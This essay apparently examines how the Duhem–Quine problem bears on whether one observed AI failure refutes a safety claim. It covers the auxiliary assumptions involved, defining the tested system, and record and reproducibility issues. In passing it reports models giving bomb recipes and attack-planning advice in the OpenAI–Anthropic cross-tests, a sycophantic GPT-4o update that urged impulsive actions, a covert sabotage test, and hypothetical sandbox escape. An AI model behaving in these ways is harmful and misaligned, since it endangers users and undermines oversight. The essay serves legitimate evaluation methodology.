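# Does one observed AI failure refute a safety claim? The Duhem–Quine problem in practice

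## Why a single failure refutes only a set of assumptions

In the philosophy of science, the Duhem–Quine thesis holds that nobody can test a hypothesis alone. Deriving a prediction from a hypothesis also requires assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and the thing under observation. When the prediction fails, the hypothesis or any of these assumptions may be wrong. The thesis is named after Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science who wrote at the turn of the twentieth century, and Willard Van Orman Quine, an American philosopher who took up the idea about fifty years later.

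The same difficulty comes up when people test statements about AI systems. A safety claim is a statement that a given AI system will never, or only rarely, behave in a specified harmful way. Its scope is the set of inputs, users, access and conditions it covers. Suppose a developer states that its model never helps a user break into someone else's computer, and a tester then publishes a transcript in which the model appears to do so. The tester considers the claim refuted. The developer replies that the transcript is fake, that the tester used a different version of the model, or that the "victim" was a practice machine that anyone may attack. Both may be arguing in good faith, and neither has made a mistake in logic.

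On the simplest reading, though, one failure refutes the developer's claim, because the claim is that such failures never happen within the scope. Logicians call this inference modus tollens: if safety claim S is true, failure F does not happen; F happened; so S is false. The philosopher Karl Popper built his account of science on it. *Karl Popper's Theory of the Empirical Basis* describes his view that scientists can use true "basic statements", his term for reports of particular observable events, to deduce that a theory is false. Favourable reports cannot prove a universal theory in the same way, however many there are, so even ten thousand refusals would not prove the developer's claim.

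### Five auxiliary assumptions

The weak point is the step from "a transcript shows the model helping an intruder" to "the model helped an intruder, within the scope of the claim". To take that step, the tester needs what philosophers call auxiliary assumptions, which are statements other than the safety claim that must be true for an observed failure to contradict it. Five of them matter for almost any reported AI failure.

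- **A1. The output occurred.** The record is genuine, and nobody invented it or cut out the part that changes its meaning.
- **A2. The system tested is the one claimed about.** The tester ran the same model, with the same instructions and surrounding software, that the developer was describing.
- **A3. The input was in scope.** The claim covered this kind of request from this kind of user.
- **A4. The output was misbehavior.** What the model produced really was the harmful thing named in the claim, and not something that resembles it.
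- **A5. The test conditions were realistic.** The setup of the test did not itself bring about behavior that would never arise in the circumstances the claim is about.

Call the safety claim S. If all five assumptions hold for the tester's transcript, then the model did the forbidden thing within the scope, and S is false. Someone who believes S and also trusts the test on all five points therefore predicts that the test will turn up no failure:

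Suppose a safety claim S and five other assumptions, A1 to A5, together imply that no failure will occur. If a failure does occur, at least one of these six statements is false.

This is still a valid modus tollens, but it refutes only the conjunction of all six statements. The statements can be true or false in 64 combinations, and the transcript rules out only the one in which all six are true. S is false in 32 of the remaining 63 and true in 31. These counts are not probabilities, since some of the combinations are far-fetched (Bayesian philosophers of science quantify how far-fetched), but they show how little deduction alone establishes about S. To conclude that S is false, the tester has to establish the other five statements.

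### Duhem's argument from optics

Duhem published the argument in 1906, in the first edition of *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*, though Brenner (1990), in *Holism a century ago*, traces its origins to the 1890s. He was arguing against the belief that an experiment can refute a proposition in physics the way reduction to absurdity does in geometry, by showing that a consequence derived from it is false.

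Duhem's most detailed example in *Physical Theory and Experiment* concerns polarized light, in which the vibrations keep to one direction. Physicists disagreed over which direction. F. E. Neumann assumed that the vibrations run parallel to what opticians call the plane of polarization, and Otto Wiener set out to prove him wrong. Wiener deduced from Neumann's assumption that a suitably polarized beam, on meeting its own reflection from a glass plate at 45 degrees, should form alternating dark and light bands parallel to the glass. When he ran the experiment, no such bands appeared, and he concluded that Neumann's assumption was false.

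But Wiener needed more than Neumann's assumption to predict the bands. He also assumed that light consists of simple periodic vibrations at right angles to the ray, that the average kinetic energy of the vibration at a point measures the brightness there, and that the darkening of a photographic plate tracks that brightness. The mathematician Henri Poincaré showed that a physicist could keep Neumann's assumption by changing only the second of these, because the missing bands do not count against Neumann if average potential energy measures brightness. On Duhem's account, Wiener had learned only that at least one assumption in the group was wrong.

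When a second model scores thousands of transcripts for misbehavior, the tester relies on the scorer as Wiener relied on his photographic plate and his measure of brightness. A developer who disputes what the scores measure is raising the same kind of objection that Poincaré raised against Wiener.

Duhem's better-known example is the speed of light in water. Newton's emission theory, which treats light as a stream of projectiles, implies that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implies the reverse. Léon Foucault compared the two speeds and found that light is slower in water. François Arago, who had proposed the comparison, thought such a result would settle the matter. Duhem answered that the experiment refuted only Newton's system of optics as a whole, including its assumptions about how water and glass act on the projectiles, and that physicists could have built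 a new particle theory to fit the result. Refuting one theory also does not prove its rival, because nobody can be sure of having listed every possible theory. James Clerk Maxwell later explained light as an electrical disturbance, a possibility Arago had not included.

Not all historians of physics accept this. Cassini (2015) criticizes Duhem's interpretation of the Foucault experiment, and of a similar one by Hippolyte Fizeau, and argues that scientists can describe the results of such experiments in terms that are neutral between the competing theories. A crucial experiment can then confirm one theory and count against its rivals, without necessarily giving sufficient reason to accept or reject any of them. In AI testing, too, tester and developer can usually agree on a neutral description of what happened ("this string of text came back from this address at this time") while still disputing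 what it proves.

Duhem thought his argument applied to physics but not to simpler sciences such as physiology, where a researcher who believes that certain nerve roots carry movement can cut one and watch what happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* reports that later philosophers have tended to extend the argument to every field, since even a test of what one gene does presupposes many beliefs about genes. Duhem himself remarked that a physiologist who uses a thermometer trusts the theory behind it. An AI tester relies on logging software, access points and scorers in the same way, even when the test looks as simple as typing a question and reading the reply.

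Duhem compared a physicist with a faulty theory to a doctor, who has to infer the source of an illness from its effects on the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and inspect each wheel. This comparison is too pessimistic for AI failures, because a judge can often examine the assumptions separately by checking the transcript against the provider's records, the version number against the one the claim covers, and the request against the published terms. Without such checks, the judge cannot tell from the failure alone whether the safety claim is false.

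Duhem thought that scientists use "good sense" to decide which assumption to give up. Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the emission theory of light for years by adding one correction after another, and gave it up after Foucault's result. Duhem wrote that logic did not compel Biot to do so, but that further resistance would have lacked good sense. Duhem also warned that nothing clouds good sense more than passions and interests, a warning that applies to anyone assessing their own product.

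Dietrich and Honenberger (2018), in *Duhem's problem revisited*, object that good sense gives a scientist no criteria. They separate two problems that share Duhem's name. The first, in which a scientist has only the logical structure of the test, has no solution. The second, in which the scientist also has information about how trustworthy each assumption is, often has one, and working scientists find such solutions daily. They approve of the philosopher Lindley Darden's procedure, which starts by reproducing the odd result, locates the components most plausibly at fault, and then compares alternative explanations. They caution that the attempt to reproduce a result also rests on assumptions. Still, a failure that reappears on a different machine under a different tester leaves fewer of those assumptions open to dispute.

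### Quine's wider version, and two theses under one name

Quine (1951) extended Duhem's thesis from physics to all beliefs. *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* pictures a person's beliefs, from casual geography to the laws of logic, as a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. When experience conflicts with the fabric, the person has to change something but has wide latitude over what. On this picture, a person can go on believing any statement, "come what may", by changing enough of the others. Someone who believes that there are brick houses on Elm Street, and sees none, could decide that he has taken a wrong turn, or even that he is hallucinating.

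Quine was not recommending this. He thought people in fact prefer the simplest revision that disturbs the fewest of their other beliefs. But readers have drawn two different theses from the passage. The modest thesis is that logic alone does not settle which of the statements used in a test is false. The radical thesis is that a person can rationally keep any claim, whatever happens. If the radical thesis were true, no developer would ever have to withdraw a safety claim because of evidence.

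The modest thesis is safe, partly because it is so weak. Verhaegh, in *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism*, defends it against an example from Elliott Sober. A woman who gets an unexpected result from a pregnancy test may reasonably wonder whether it is a false positive. It would be unreasonable for her to revise her opinion of the kit's general reliability, because finding that out takes a different experiment. Sober concludes that scientists have reasons to treat the hypothesis under test differently from the assumptions they use in testing it. Verhaegh agrees about the woman but replies that Quine never denied it, because Quine's point concerned only what logic compels, and there are other reasonable ways of choosing which assumption to give up. Sober's example is the useful part of this exchange for someone judging an AI failure. Most of the assumptions in a decent test already had evidence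 behind them, and the failure alone is a poor reason to start doubting them.

### Objections to the radical thesis

In *The Duhemian Argument*, Adolf Grünbaum (1960) disputed the claim that attempts to refute an isolated hypothesis must always be inconclusive. To keep the hypothesis, a defender needs a replacement set of assumptions that, combined with it, leads to the observed result. Logic doesn't guarantee that a non-trivial set of this kind exists, and Grünbaum argued that the defender has to show in each case that there is one (Grünbaum, 1976, a reprint of the argument). In the hacking example, the developer can't rescue the safety claim just by saying "something must have been wrong with the test". They have to identify a specific fault and show that, given this fault, even a model that never helps intruders would have produced this transcript.

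Anyone can save a hypothesis from contrary evidence by changing what its words mean. Grünbaum's example, as Verhaegh recounts it, is the hypothesis that ordinary buttermilk is highly toxic to humans. Someone who has watched people drink buttermilk in good health can still hold on to it by using "ordinary buttermilk" to mean arsenic. So the thesis that a hypothesis can always survive is trivially true if such changes of meaning are allowed, and false if they are not. In a 1962 letter, Quine found this argument persuasive and said that the thesis as he had used it was "probably trivial". Decades later he also called his 1951 formulation "needlessly strong", and wrote of clusters of sentences just large enough to imply something observable, rather than the whole of science. Verhaegh reads this as a shift of emphasis rather than a retreat.

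Duhem had met the manoeuvre of changing a term's meaning in physics. The philosopher Édouard Le Roy had argued that no experiment could refute the law that a freely falling body accelerates uniformly, because if a body accelerated unevenly, physicists would simply say that it was not falling freely. A developer can unintentionally make the same kind of claim. "The model does not help intruders when people use it as intended" cannot be refuted if every failure counts as proof that somebody was not using it as intended. Duhem granted that experiment may be unable to refute such a statement by itself. But physicists can still reject it as part of a larger theory, when corrections and excuses accumulate until they prefer to start again. For centuries they had treated it as beyond question that light travels in straight lines, and had attributed the diffraction effects that Francesco Grimaldi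 observed to some source of error. Eventually they tired of doing so and dropped the principle.

Larry Laudan's objection, in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, is the most useful in practice. He begins from an ambiguity in Quine's word "can". People are psychologically able to cling to a belief against overwhelming evidence, but Laudan finds no argument in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that doing so is rational. Quine's reasoning does show that a defender can always make a theory logically compatible with awkward evidence by dropping whichever assumption connected the two. Compatibility is a very low standard, though, because a theory may be compatible with the evidence without entailing it, explaining it or being supported by it.

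Rejecting an assumption usually also means giving up the other explanations and evidence that depended on it. For example, a developer might respond to the hacking transcript by declaring the test software unreliable. If that software also ran the thousands of trials in which the model refused, and those trials were the reason for believing the safety claim, the developer has discarded its own evidence along with the tester's, leaving a claim that is compatible with any result but has no evidence to support it.

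In Quine's defense, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he regards the rules of good reasoning to which Laudan appeals as also beliefs in the same web, open to revision. Taking them for granted therefore begs the question against him. This argument has some philosophical force, but it is of little help to a developer, who relied on the ordinary rules when it offered test results as evidence and cannot drop them for the one result it dislikes.

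### Popper on accepted assumptions, Lakatos on repairs

Popper knew that tests need assumptions. In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (2025), excerpts from his main work, he describes scientists deducing predictions from a theory with the help of other statements, "previously accepted". He replies to the Duhemian that testers agree on what to accept for a test, and that the refutation holds relative to this agreement. The agreement also covers the observation itself, since Popper held that scientists accept basic statements by a "free decision", which experience can prompt but cannot justify.

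Critics have long complained that this makes refutation a matter of convention. If the tester decides to accept the transcript and the developer decides not to, the theory of free decisions gives neither a reason to change position. Popper gives part of an answer in a 1963 passage that Verhaegh quotes, where he says that the temporary successes of our theories let us attribute a refutation, with reasonable success, to a definite part of the theoretical maze. Rowbottom (2010) develops the idea in *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses*, arguing that scientists can test auxiliary hypotheses too, and that how well each has stood up to testing can help them decide where to place the blame. An agreement to trust a logging system that has passed its own checks is therefore a convention with evidence behind it. Such an agreement is better still if both sides make it before anyone knows the result,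 because neither can then choose its assumptions to suit the outcome.

In a 1970 essay, the philosopher Imre Lakatos described how defenders of a scientific research programme respond when its predictions fail. They refuse to give up a hard core of claims and instead adjust a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions around it. Lakatos did not regard this as cheating. He called an adjustment progressive if it yields predictions that nobody would otherwise have made and some of them come true, and degenerating if it only absorbs failures that have already happened.

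The standard examples come from astronomy. When Newton's theory gave the wrong orbit for Uranus, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that the Sun has only seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Newton's theory also gave the wrong orbit for Mercury, and astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun. Vulcan did not exist, and physicists could not satisfactorily explain Mercury's orbit until Einstein's general theory of relativity, which replaced Newton's.

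Both repairs kept the theory and predicted something new. When each was proposed, a careful observer could not have told the good one from the bad one by its form. Only the search that followed separated them. This limits Lakatos's distinction, which can be applied to a repair only after someone has tested it. Lakatos himself, as Laudan reports, suspected that sufficiently talented and well-funded advocates could make almost any theory look respectable. The distinction does clarify what a defender must provide, however. If the model helped the intruder only because of a fault in the test software, the behavior should disappear when somebody corrects the fault and reruns the test. Like the astronomers, a developer who offers that explanation has made a prediction that others can check. When there is no such prediction and no independent evidence for the fault, the explanation is an ad hoc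 rescue, a change to an auxiliary assumption made only to save the claim.

### Claims that one case can prove, and claims that one case barely touches

Refuting the safety claim requires all five assumptions because the claim is universal and limited to a scope. One authenticated case proves an existence claim, such as "the model can write a working program for breaking into a computer". The tester only has to show that the output occurred, that it came from the model in question, and that the program works. It doesn't matter whether the request was in scope, whether the tester coaxed the model with absurd role-play in a laboratory, or whether the developer's policy would count the result as harmless research, because a model that wrote the program under those conditions is able to write it.

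Developers often concede something when they reply to a failure. A developer who answers the hacking transcript with "that request was outside the scope" may well save the universal claim, but has accepted that the output is genuine and came from its own model. Unless the developer also disputes that the program works, it has conceded the existence claim. That claim may be the one that matters for some decisions, such as how closely to guard a copy of the model.

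The difference comes more from the wording than from the grammar. To deny that something never happens within a scope is to assert that it happens there at least once, which is also an existence claim. Proving it takes all five assumptions because it specifies the scope and the conditions. A capability claim can require similar assumptions. For example, "the model can help a novice break into a company" raises the same questions about who the user was and how realistic the test was. Existence claims also have the opposite weakness to universal ones. A hundred failed attempts to get a dangerous program out of a model do not refute the claim that it can write one, since the next attempt might succeed.

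Statistical claims, that something happens at no more than a stated rate, are different because they allow for occasional failures. If the developer had said that its model helps intruders in at most one request in 10,000, the transcript would not contradict the claim even if all five of the tester's assumptions held. If the model failed at exactly that rate and the requests were independent, 10,000 requests would produce at least one failure about 63 percent of the time. A single transcript rules out a rate of zero and very little else, so a judge who wants to test the claim needs to know how many requests the tester made before finding it.

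## Stating which system the safety claim is about

Assumption A2 was that the tester ran the same system the developer was describing. Nobody can check this until the developer specifies the system. The claim "our model never helps a user break into someone else's computer" doesn't specify one, because "our model" could mean the weights alone, the weights with a system prompt, an agent that can run commands, or the app as deployed on a particular day. The same transcript can refute the claim under one of these readings but not under another.

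### Four things that "our model" can mean

A model's weights are its trained numbers, without the software around them. An unconditional safety claim about the weights is the strongest a developer can make, because it covers every setting in which anyone might run them. Almost any authentic failure counts against it, whether it occurred in the public app or in a laboratory with every protection switched off. A failure doesn't count if something other than these weights produced it, for example if someone retrained the model before the test and so changed the weights.

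Developers or their business customers usually add a system prompt, standing instructions placed before the user's input, which can noticeably change a model's responses. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), a report on its tests of the models, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its other recent models. The safety instructions in the system prompt on claude.ai, the company's chat site, improved the model's handling of such requests. If a safety claim covers the model with that prompt, only failures with the prompt in place count against it. These include cases where a user talked the model out of its instructions, because the developer put them there to withstand users.

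An agent also has a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns. The tools limit what can go wrong, since a model without a command line can write a program for breaking into a computer but can't run it. Suppose the claim is about a coding agent that runs in a closed environment with no internet connection. If a tester connects the same model to the internet and it breaks into a company's server, the failure counts against a claim about the weights but not against the claim about the agent. If the agent escapes its closed environment and breaks into the server, the failure counts against both claims, because the developer relied on that environment to prevent it.

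The fourth possibility is the product on a particular date, with its safeguards running. Safeguards are protections outside the model's training, such as classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests or outputs. A harmful draft that a classifier blocks doesn't count against a claim about the product, because it never reaches the user. But the claim covers everything the product returns, including text that its main model didn't write. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), when Anthropic's Fable 5.2 blocks a high-risk request, an older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. If someone asks Fable 5.2 for help with a cyberattack and gets it, the help may therefore have come from Opus 4.8, which would be a failure of the product but not of the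 Fable weights. The date matters because developers keep adjusting these protections. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55 percent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, though it says the safeguards are equally robust.

A failure of the product usually counts against a safety claim about the weights as well, but a failure of the weights on their own doesn't count against a claim about the product. If the weights behave well with no protection, the product probably will too, whereas a product's clean record may be due to its classifiers.

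### The case for judging the product

In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property*, published on AI as Normal Technology, that safety questions cannot be answered without context. One of their examples is phishing, in which an attacker's email tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment. Like a genuine email, it may announce an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click. The harm is in the linked page, which the model isn't given, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write emails at all. Similarly, someone spreading disinformation can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context separately. They conclude that defenses against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for instance in email scanners.

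If this is right, no weights could satisfy the claim "our model never assists phishing", and a developer should not make it. But a system could satisfy the claim "our email service blocks messages that link to known phishing pages", and a tester could refute it.

Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with misuse, and think their argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and other failures. They also accept that some content, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, is harmful however it is used, and that it is important to train models to refuse requests for it.

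Snover's *AI Safety Is a Category Error* goes further, using the example of an app that can only answer "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", however clever the model inside it is. Snover credits this limit to the engineer who built the system rather than to the AI. This is correct about the app, where the engineer controls everything between the model and the world, but nobody can write out a similar list of permitted outputs for an agent with a command line.

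### The case for judging the model

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The practice of reusing weights supports this modest position. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone and Mythos, with looser safeguards, to vetted people and organizations. Mythos 5.1 also powers Claude Security, a vulnerability-scanning service for code that is available to all of Anthropic's enterprise customers. A dangerous tendency in those weights could show up in any of the three, and a classifier attached to Fable would not protect users of the others.

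A model can also lose its safeguards, since a thief who copies the weights leaves the classifiers behind, and anyone who downloads an openly released model can run it without them.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic reported a low level of misaligned behavior, such as deception, for Mythos 5 and inferred a similar level for Fable 5 because the underlying model is the same. The inference is reasonable for tendencies that come from the weights, but not for anything that depends on the safeguards. The same reasoning has to apply to bad results. If a tester catches Mythos 5 deceiving a user, that is evidence against Fable 5 too, and the developer can't reply that Mythos is a different product.

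Whether a safety claim should be about the product or the weights depends on who controls the system around the weights. If the developer runs the only copy behind its own safeguards, users mainly need a claim about the product. Once other people can run the weights with their own prompts or without safeguards, only a claim about the weights covers those uses.

### The OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests

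In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and they published the results on 27 August. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards outside its models so that they would not interfere with the tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute also relaxes such safeguards in some of its testing.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise, in which a version of Claude acted as an automated auditor that invented situations, played the user and wrote system prompts for the model under test. When a system prompt encouraged it, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were often more willing than the testers expected to cooperate with clearly harmful requests. The models gave advice on planning attacks on sporting events and recipes for improvised bombs. Some requests needed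 a flimsy pretext or several tries, but a direct request was usually enough.

The testers had run the weights with the auditor's system prompts and without some of the usual filters. They reached the models through the API, which programmers use to send requests from their own software. Bowman and colleagues said they wanted to study the models "rather than the traits of any product", and warned that many of their findings would not carry over to ChatGPT, which can include further instructions and filters. Their transcripts refute the claim "GPT-4o's weights never help anyone plan an attack". They neither refute nor support "ChatGPT never helps anyone plan an attack", because nobody in the exercise tested whether ChatGPT's own safeguards would have stopped those replies.

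Readers could easily miss this distinction. In its half of the exercise, OpenAI (2025) described GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini as the models "powering ChatGPT at the time", and eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* used almost the same words for the models Anthropic had tested. Techzine moved from the API results to a lawsuit in which the parents of a 16-year-old who died claim that ChatGPT had confirmed his suicidal thoughts. It mentioned the companies' warning that the tests don't accurately reflect commercial products only after that. VentureBeat's headline was about what businesses must add to their evaluations of GPT-5, which neither company had included in the exercise.

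The scaffold also caused trouble. Anthropic's testers used their own simple text-only scaffold, built for Claude models, instead of the tool functions in OpenAI's API. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6 percent of all transcripts, most often by claiming to use a tool and then ending their turn without doing so. Someone who saw only one of these transcripts might conclude that o3 lies about its work. Bowman and colleagues say the scaffold is "almost certainly" to blame for these errors, though they don't think it substantially affected their results on misuse.

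A scaffold can also make a model look safer than it is. In a test of covert sabotage, the Claude models succeeded significantly more often than OpenAI's. The testers attributed most of the gap to their scaffold, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns and may have particularly handicapped OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3. A claim that o3 is bad at sabotage, based on this test, would therefore apply only to o3 in that scaffold.

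### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A product can also change while its name stays the same. By May 2025, a year after launch, OpenAI had given "the custom GPT-4o model used by ChatGPT" (Willison, 2025) five major updates, each involving new training. The last update made the model noticeably sycophantic. It tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them into impulsive actions.

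According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing a GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It didn't announce the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. Late on Sunday it altered the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version back before paying users, The Decoder (2025) reported on Tuesday. Over those six days, "GPT-4o in ChatGPT" referred to at least three combinations of weights and system prompt, and for part of that time two people asking the same question could get answers from different weights.

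Suppose OpenAI had claimed that GPT-4o doesn't urge users into impulsive decisions, and a user posted a screenshot from Saturday 26 April in which it did. The screenshot counts against the product as it was that Saturday, but not against the version OpenAI restored the following Tuesday. Likewise, a tester who asks the same question on Wednesday and gets a sensible answer hasn't shown that the screenshot is fake.

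A developer could abuse this by attributing every failure to a version it has just withdrawn. But any safety claim OpenAI was making to ChatGPT users on that Saturday applied to the version they were getting. Users hadn't chosen the update, and OpenAI later conceded that it hadn't said enough about the changes in its release notes.

It is also unclear how much of this failure came from the weights. OpenAI believes that changes in training, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of the user sometimes made the behavior worse. Memory is part of the product, so somebody testing the new weights without it might have seen a milder problem. In another case, xAI blamed the prompt alone when its chatbot Grok gave off-topic political replies in May 2025.

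Safeguards can change just as quickly. When Anthropic released Fable 5, its system card disclosed that the company would secretly limit the model's help with developing the most advanced AI models, for example by altering the user's prompt. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic reversed this within 48 hours after a strong negative reaction. A later edition of the card describes a safeguard that passes such requests to an Opus model instead. A researcher who found Fable 5 strangely poor at this work in its first two days may have been measuring the hidden safeguard rather than the weights, and could not have told which from the replies alone.

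### How system cards and laws identify the system

Anthropic's recent system cards identify the tested system much more carefully than the press reports on the cross-tests did. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company says that it notes which of the two it tested each time, and that results come from the final snapshot, a copy of the model saved at the end of training, unless noted otherwise. The card also describes a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards.

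Even so, the name Mythos 5.1 refers to two things in that card. In the explanation of the tests, it is a version that "has no safeguards" and so shows what the model can do. In the summary, it is the product for vetted customers, with "more permissive safeguards" than Fable's. Those customers might not encounter a failure found in the tested version. Similarly, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests among the models compared when running as an agent. The test settings included Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Claude Code is a product, but Anthropic ran these tests "without the additional safeguards we apply in production".

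Outside testers may have yet another version. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released one. If the early version couldn't do some dangerous piece of AI research, the released one probably can't either. Misbehavior in the early version is weaker evidence about the released one, because later training may have removed it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) deals with this by making its claims about "covered models", giving coverage dates, and including separate notes on unreleased models.

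Laws define "model" and "system" inconsistently. The EU AI Act imposes separate duties for each. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks and be part of many systems, but it becomes a system only with further components, such as a user interface. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025 defines an AI *model* in nearly the same words the EU uses for a *system*, and classes models as "frontier" if their training used more than 10^26 computing operations. Colorado's AI Act, as enacted in 2024, covers systems, mainly those that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans.

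The rules on modification differ even more:

| Law | What counts as a significant change |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for systems | A change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose |
| European Commission guidelines of 2025, for general-purpose models | As a rule of thumb, when one company modifies another's model, using more than a third of the original training computation |
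| California | Deploying a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, which requires a new transparency report |
| Colorado, as enacted in 2024 | A deliberate change to a system that creates a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination |

The Commission's guidelines treat further training by the original developer as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the sycophantic GPT-4o and its predecessor would presumably be one model in EU law. These rules determine who must file which documents. They are a poor guide to whether a failure refutes a claim, because a new system prompt needs no training computation and can still cause or stop the behavior in question. A developer who responds to a failure by pointing out that the model is legally new or unchanged hasn't shown whether the change affected the behavior.

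### The claim rewritten

The developer in the hacking example could have written this instead:

> From 1 to 30 June 2026, our coding assistant does not give users working code or instructions for breaking into a computer they have no permission to enter. This claim covers the assistant on our website, which uses the 20 May 2026 snapshot of the weights, version 14 of our system prompt, version 3 of our input and output classifiers, and a code editor and a command line without internet access. When a classifier blocks a request, we refuse it and do not pass it to another model. The claim lapses when we change any of these parts.

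Suppose the website gives a user a working break-in program on 12 June. This failure counts against the claim. The developer can't reply that the classifiers would normally have caught it, because the claim covers the assistant with its classifiers running. A failure wouldn't count if a tester produced it through the API with their own system prompt, or if it happened in July, after the developer had moved to version 15 of the prompt. But the developer has no safety claim about version 15 until they test it and make a new one.

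Testers also need a way to find out which version they tested. In April 2025, ChatGPT users had little information about the version beyond the name GPT-4o. The developer could show the snapshot and prompt version with each reply, or record them and release them when someone reports a failure.

The rewritten claim promises much less than the original, and nothing at all to a business that builds its own service on the same weights. If the developer wants to reassure such customers, it needs a second claim, for example:

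> With any system prompt and all classifiers switched off, the 20 May 2026 snapshot cannot write a working program for breaking into a fully updated copy of our customers' server software.

One working program would refute this second claim, even if the tester had obtained it under conditions that no ordinary user could reproduce.

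## Establishing that the failure happened

A working break-in program doesn't by itself refute the developer's second claim, because a human programmer could have written it. The tester also has to show that the snapshot produced it (assumption A1). The obvious check is to send the same prompt again, but a refusal wouldn't show that the tester invented the first reply, because language models often answer the same prompt differently.

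### Why the same prompt gives different replies

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly this choice favors the most likely tokens. One unlikely pick near the start of a reply can turn a refusal into the beginning of an answer, and the later tokens then tend to continue that answer.

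In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five seeds (numbers that fix the sequence of random draws). Another model labeled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model tested, 18 to 28 percent of the prompts got more than one label. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so the seed shouldn't matter, yet 5 to 12 percent of the prompts still got more than one label. Some of this variation came from the labeling model, whose inconsistency alone accounted for at least 9 of the 81 prompts that changed in one of the tested models.

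Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why a model can give different replies to the same prompt at temperature 0. The lab sent a Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order of the additions, so a user's reply can depend on how busy the server is. When the lab rewrote the calculations to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 replies were identical.

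These rounding differences seldom matter when the model is nearly certain. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several types of GPU (the chips that run these models) and found negligible variation for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant variation between 0.2 and 0.8. A busy server may change a reply when the model was about equally likely to give a different one, but it is a poor explanation for the loss of a near-certain refusal.

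Testers who run open-weight models can now make the output reproducible. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of SGLang, a program for running models, that gives the same reply whenever the user supplies the same seed, with an average slowdown of about 34 percent. If a tester publishes the weights, prompt, settings and seed, anybody with the same hardware and software can check the output with a single run. Users of commercial models usually can't do this. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that identical requests may get slightly different replies over time. Anyone judging whether one of these models failed therefore depends mainly on records of the original output.

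### Records of an output

Five kinds of record are common, and the table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Record | What someone could fake | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Cropped screenshot | All of it, since anyone can edit the text of a web page in their browser before capturing it | Everything outside the frame, such as an earlier request to write exactly these words |
| Full transcript | All of it, since it is plain text | The system prompt, the product's memory of the user, and replies the user discarded before getting this one |
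| Share link to a copy of the conversation on the provider's site | Very little of the text | Custom instructions, uploaded files, discarded replies and the exact version |
| API log with version and settings | All of it, since the tester keeps the log, though the provider can check it against its own records | Other attempts, and anything the provider did to the request after receiving it |
| Provider's server log | Nothing, for an outsider, though the provider could alter it | Deleted conversations, and whatever the provider decides not to release |

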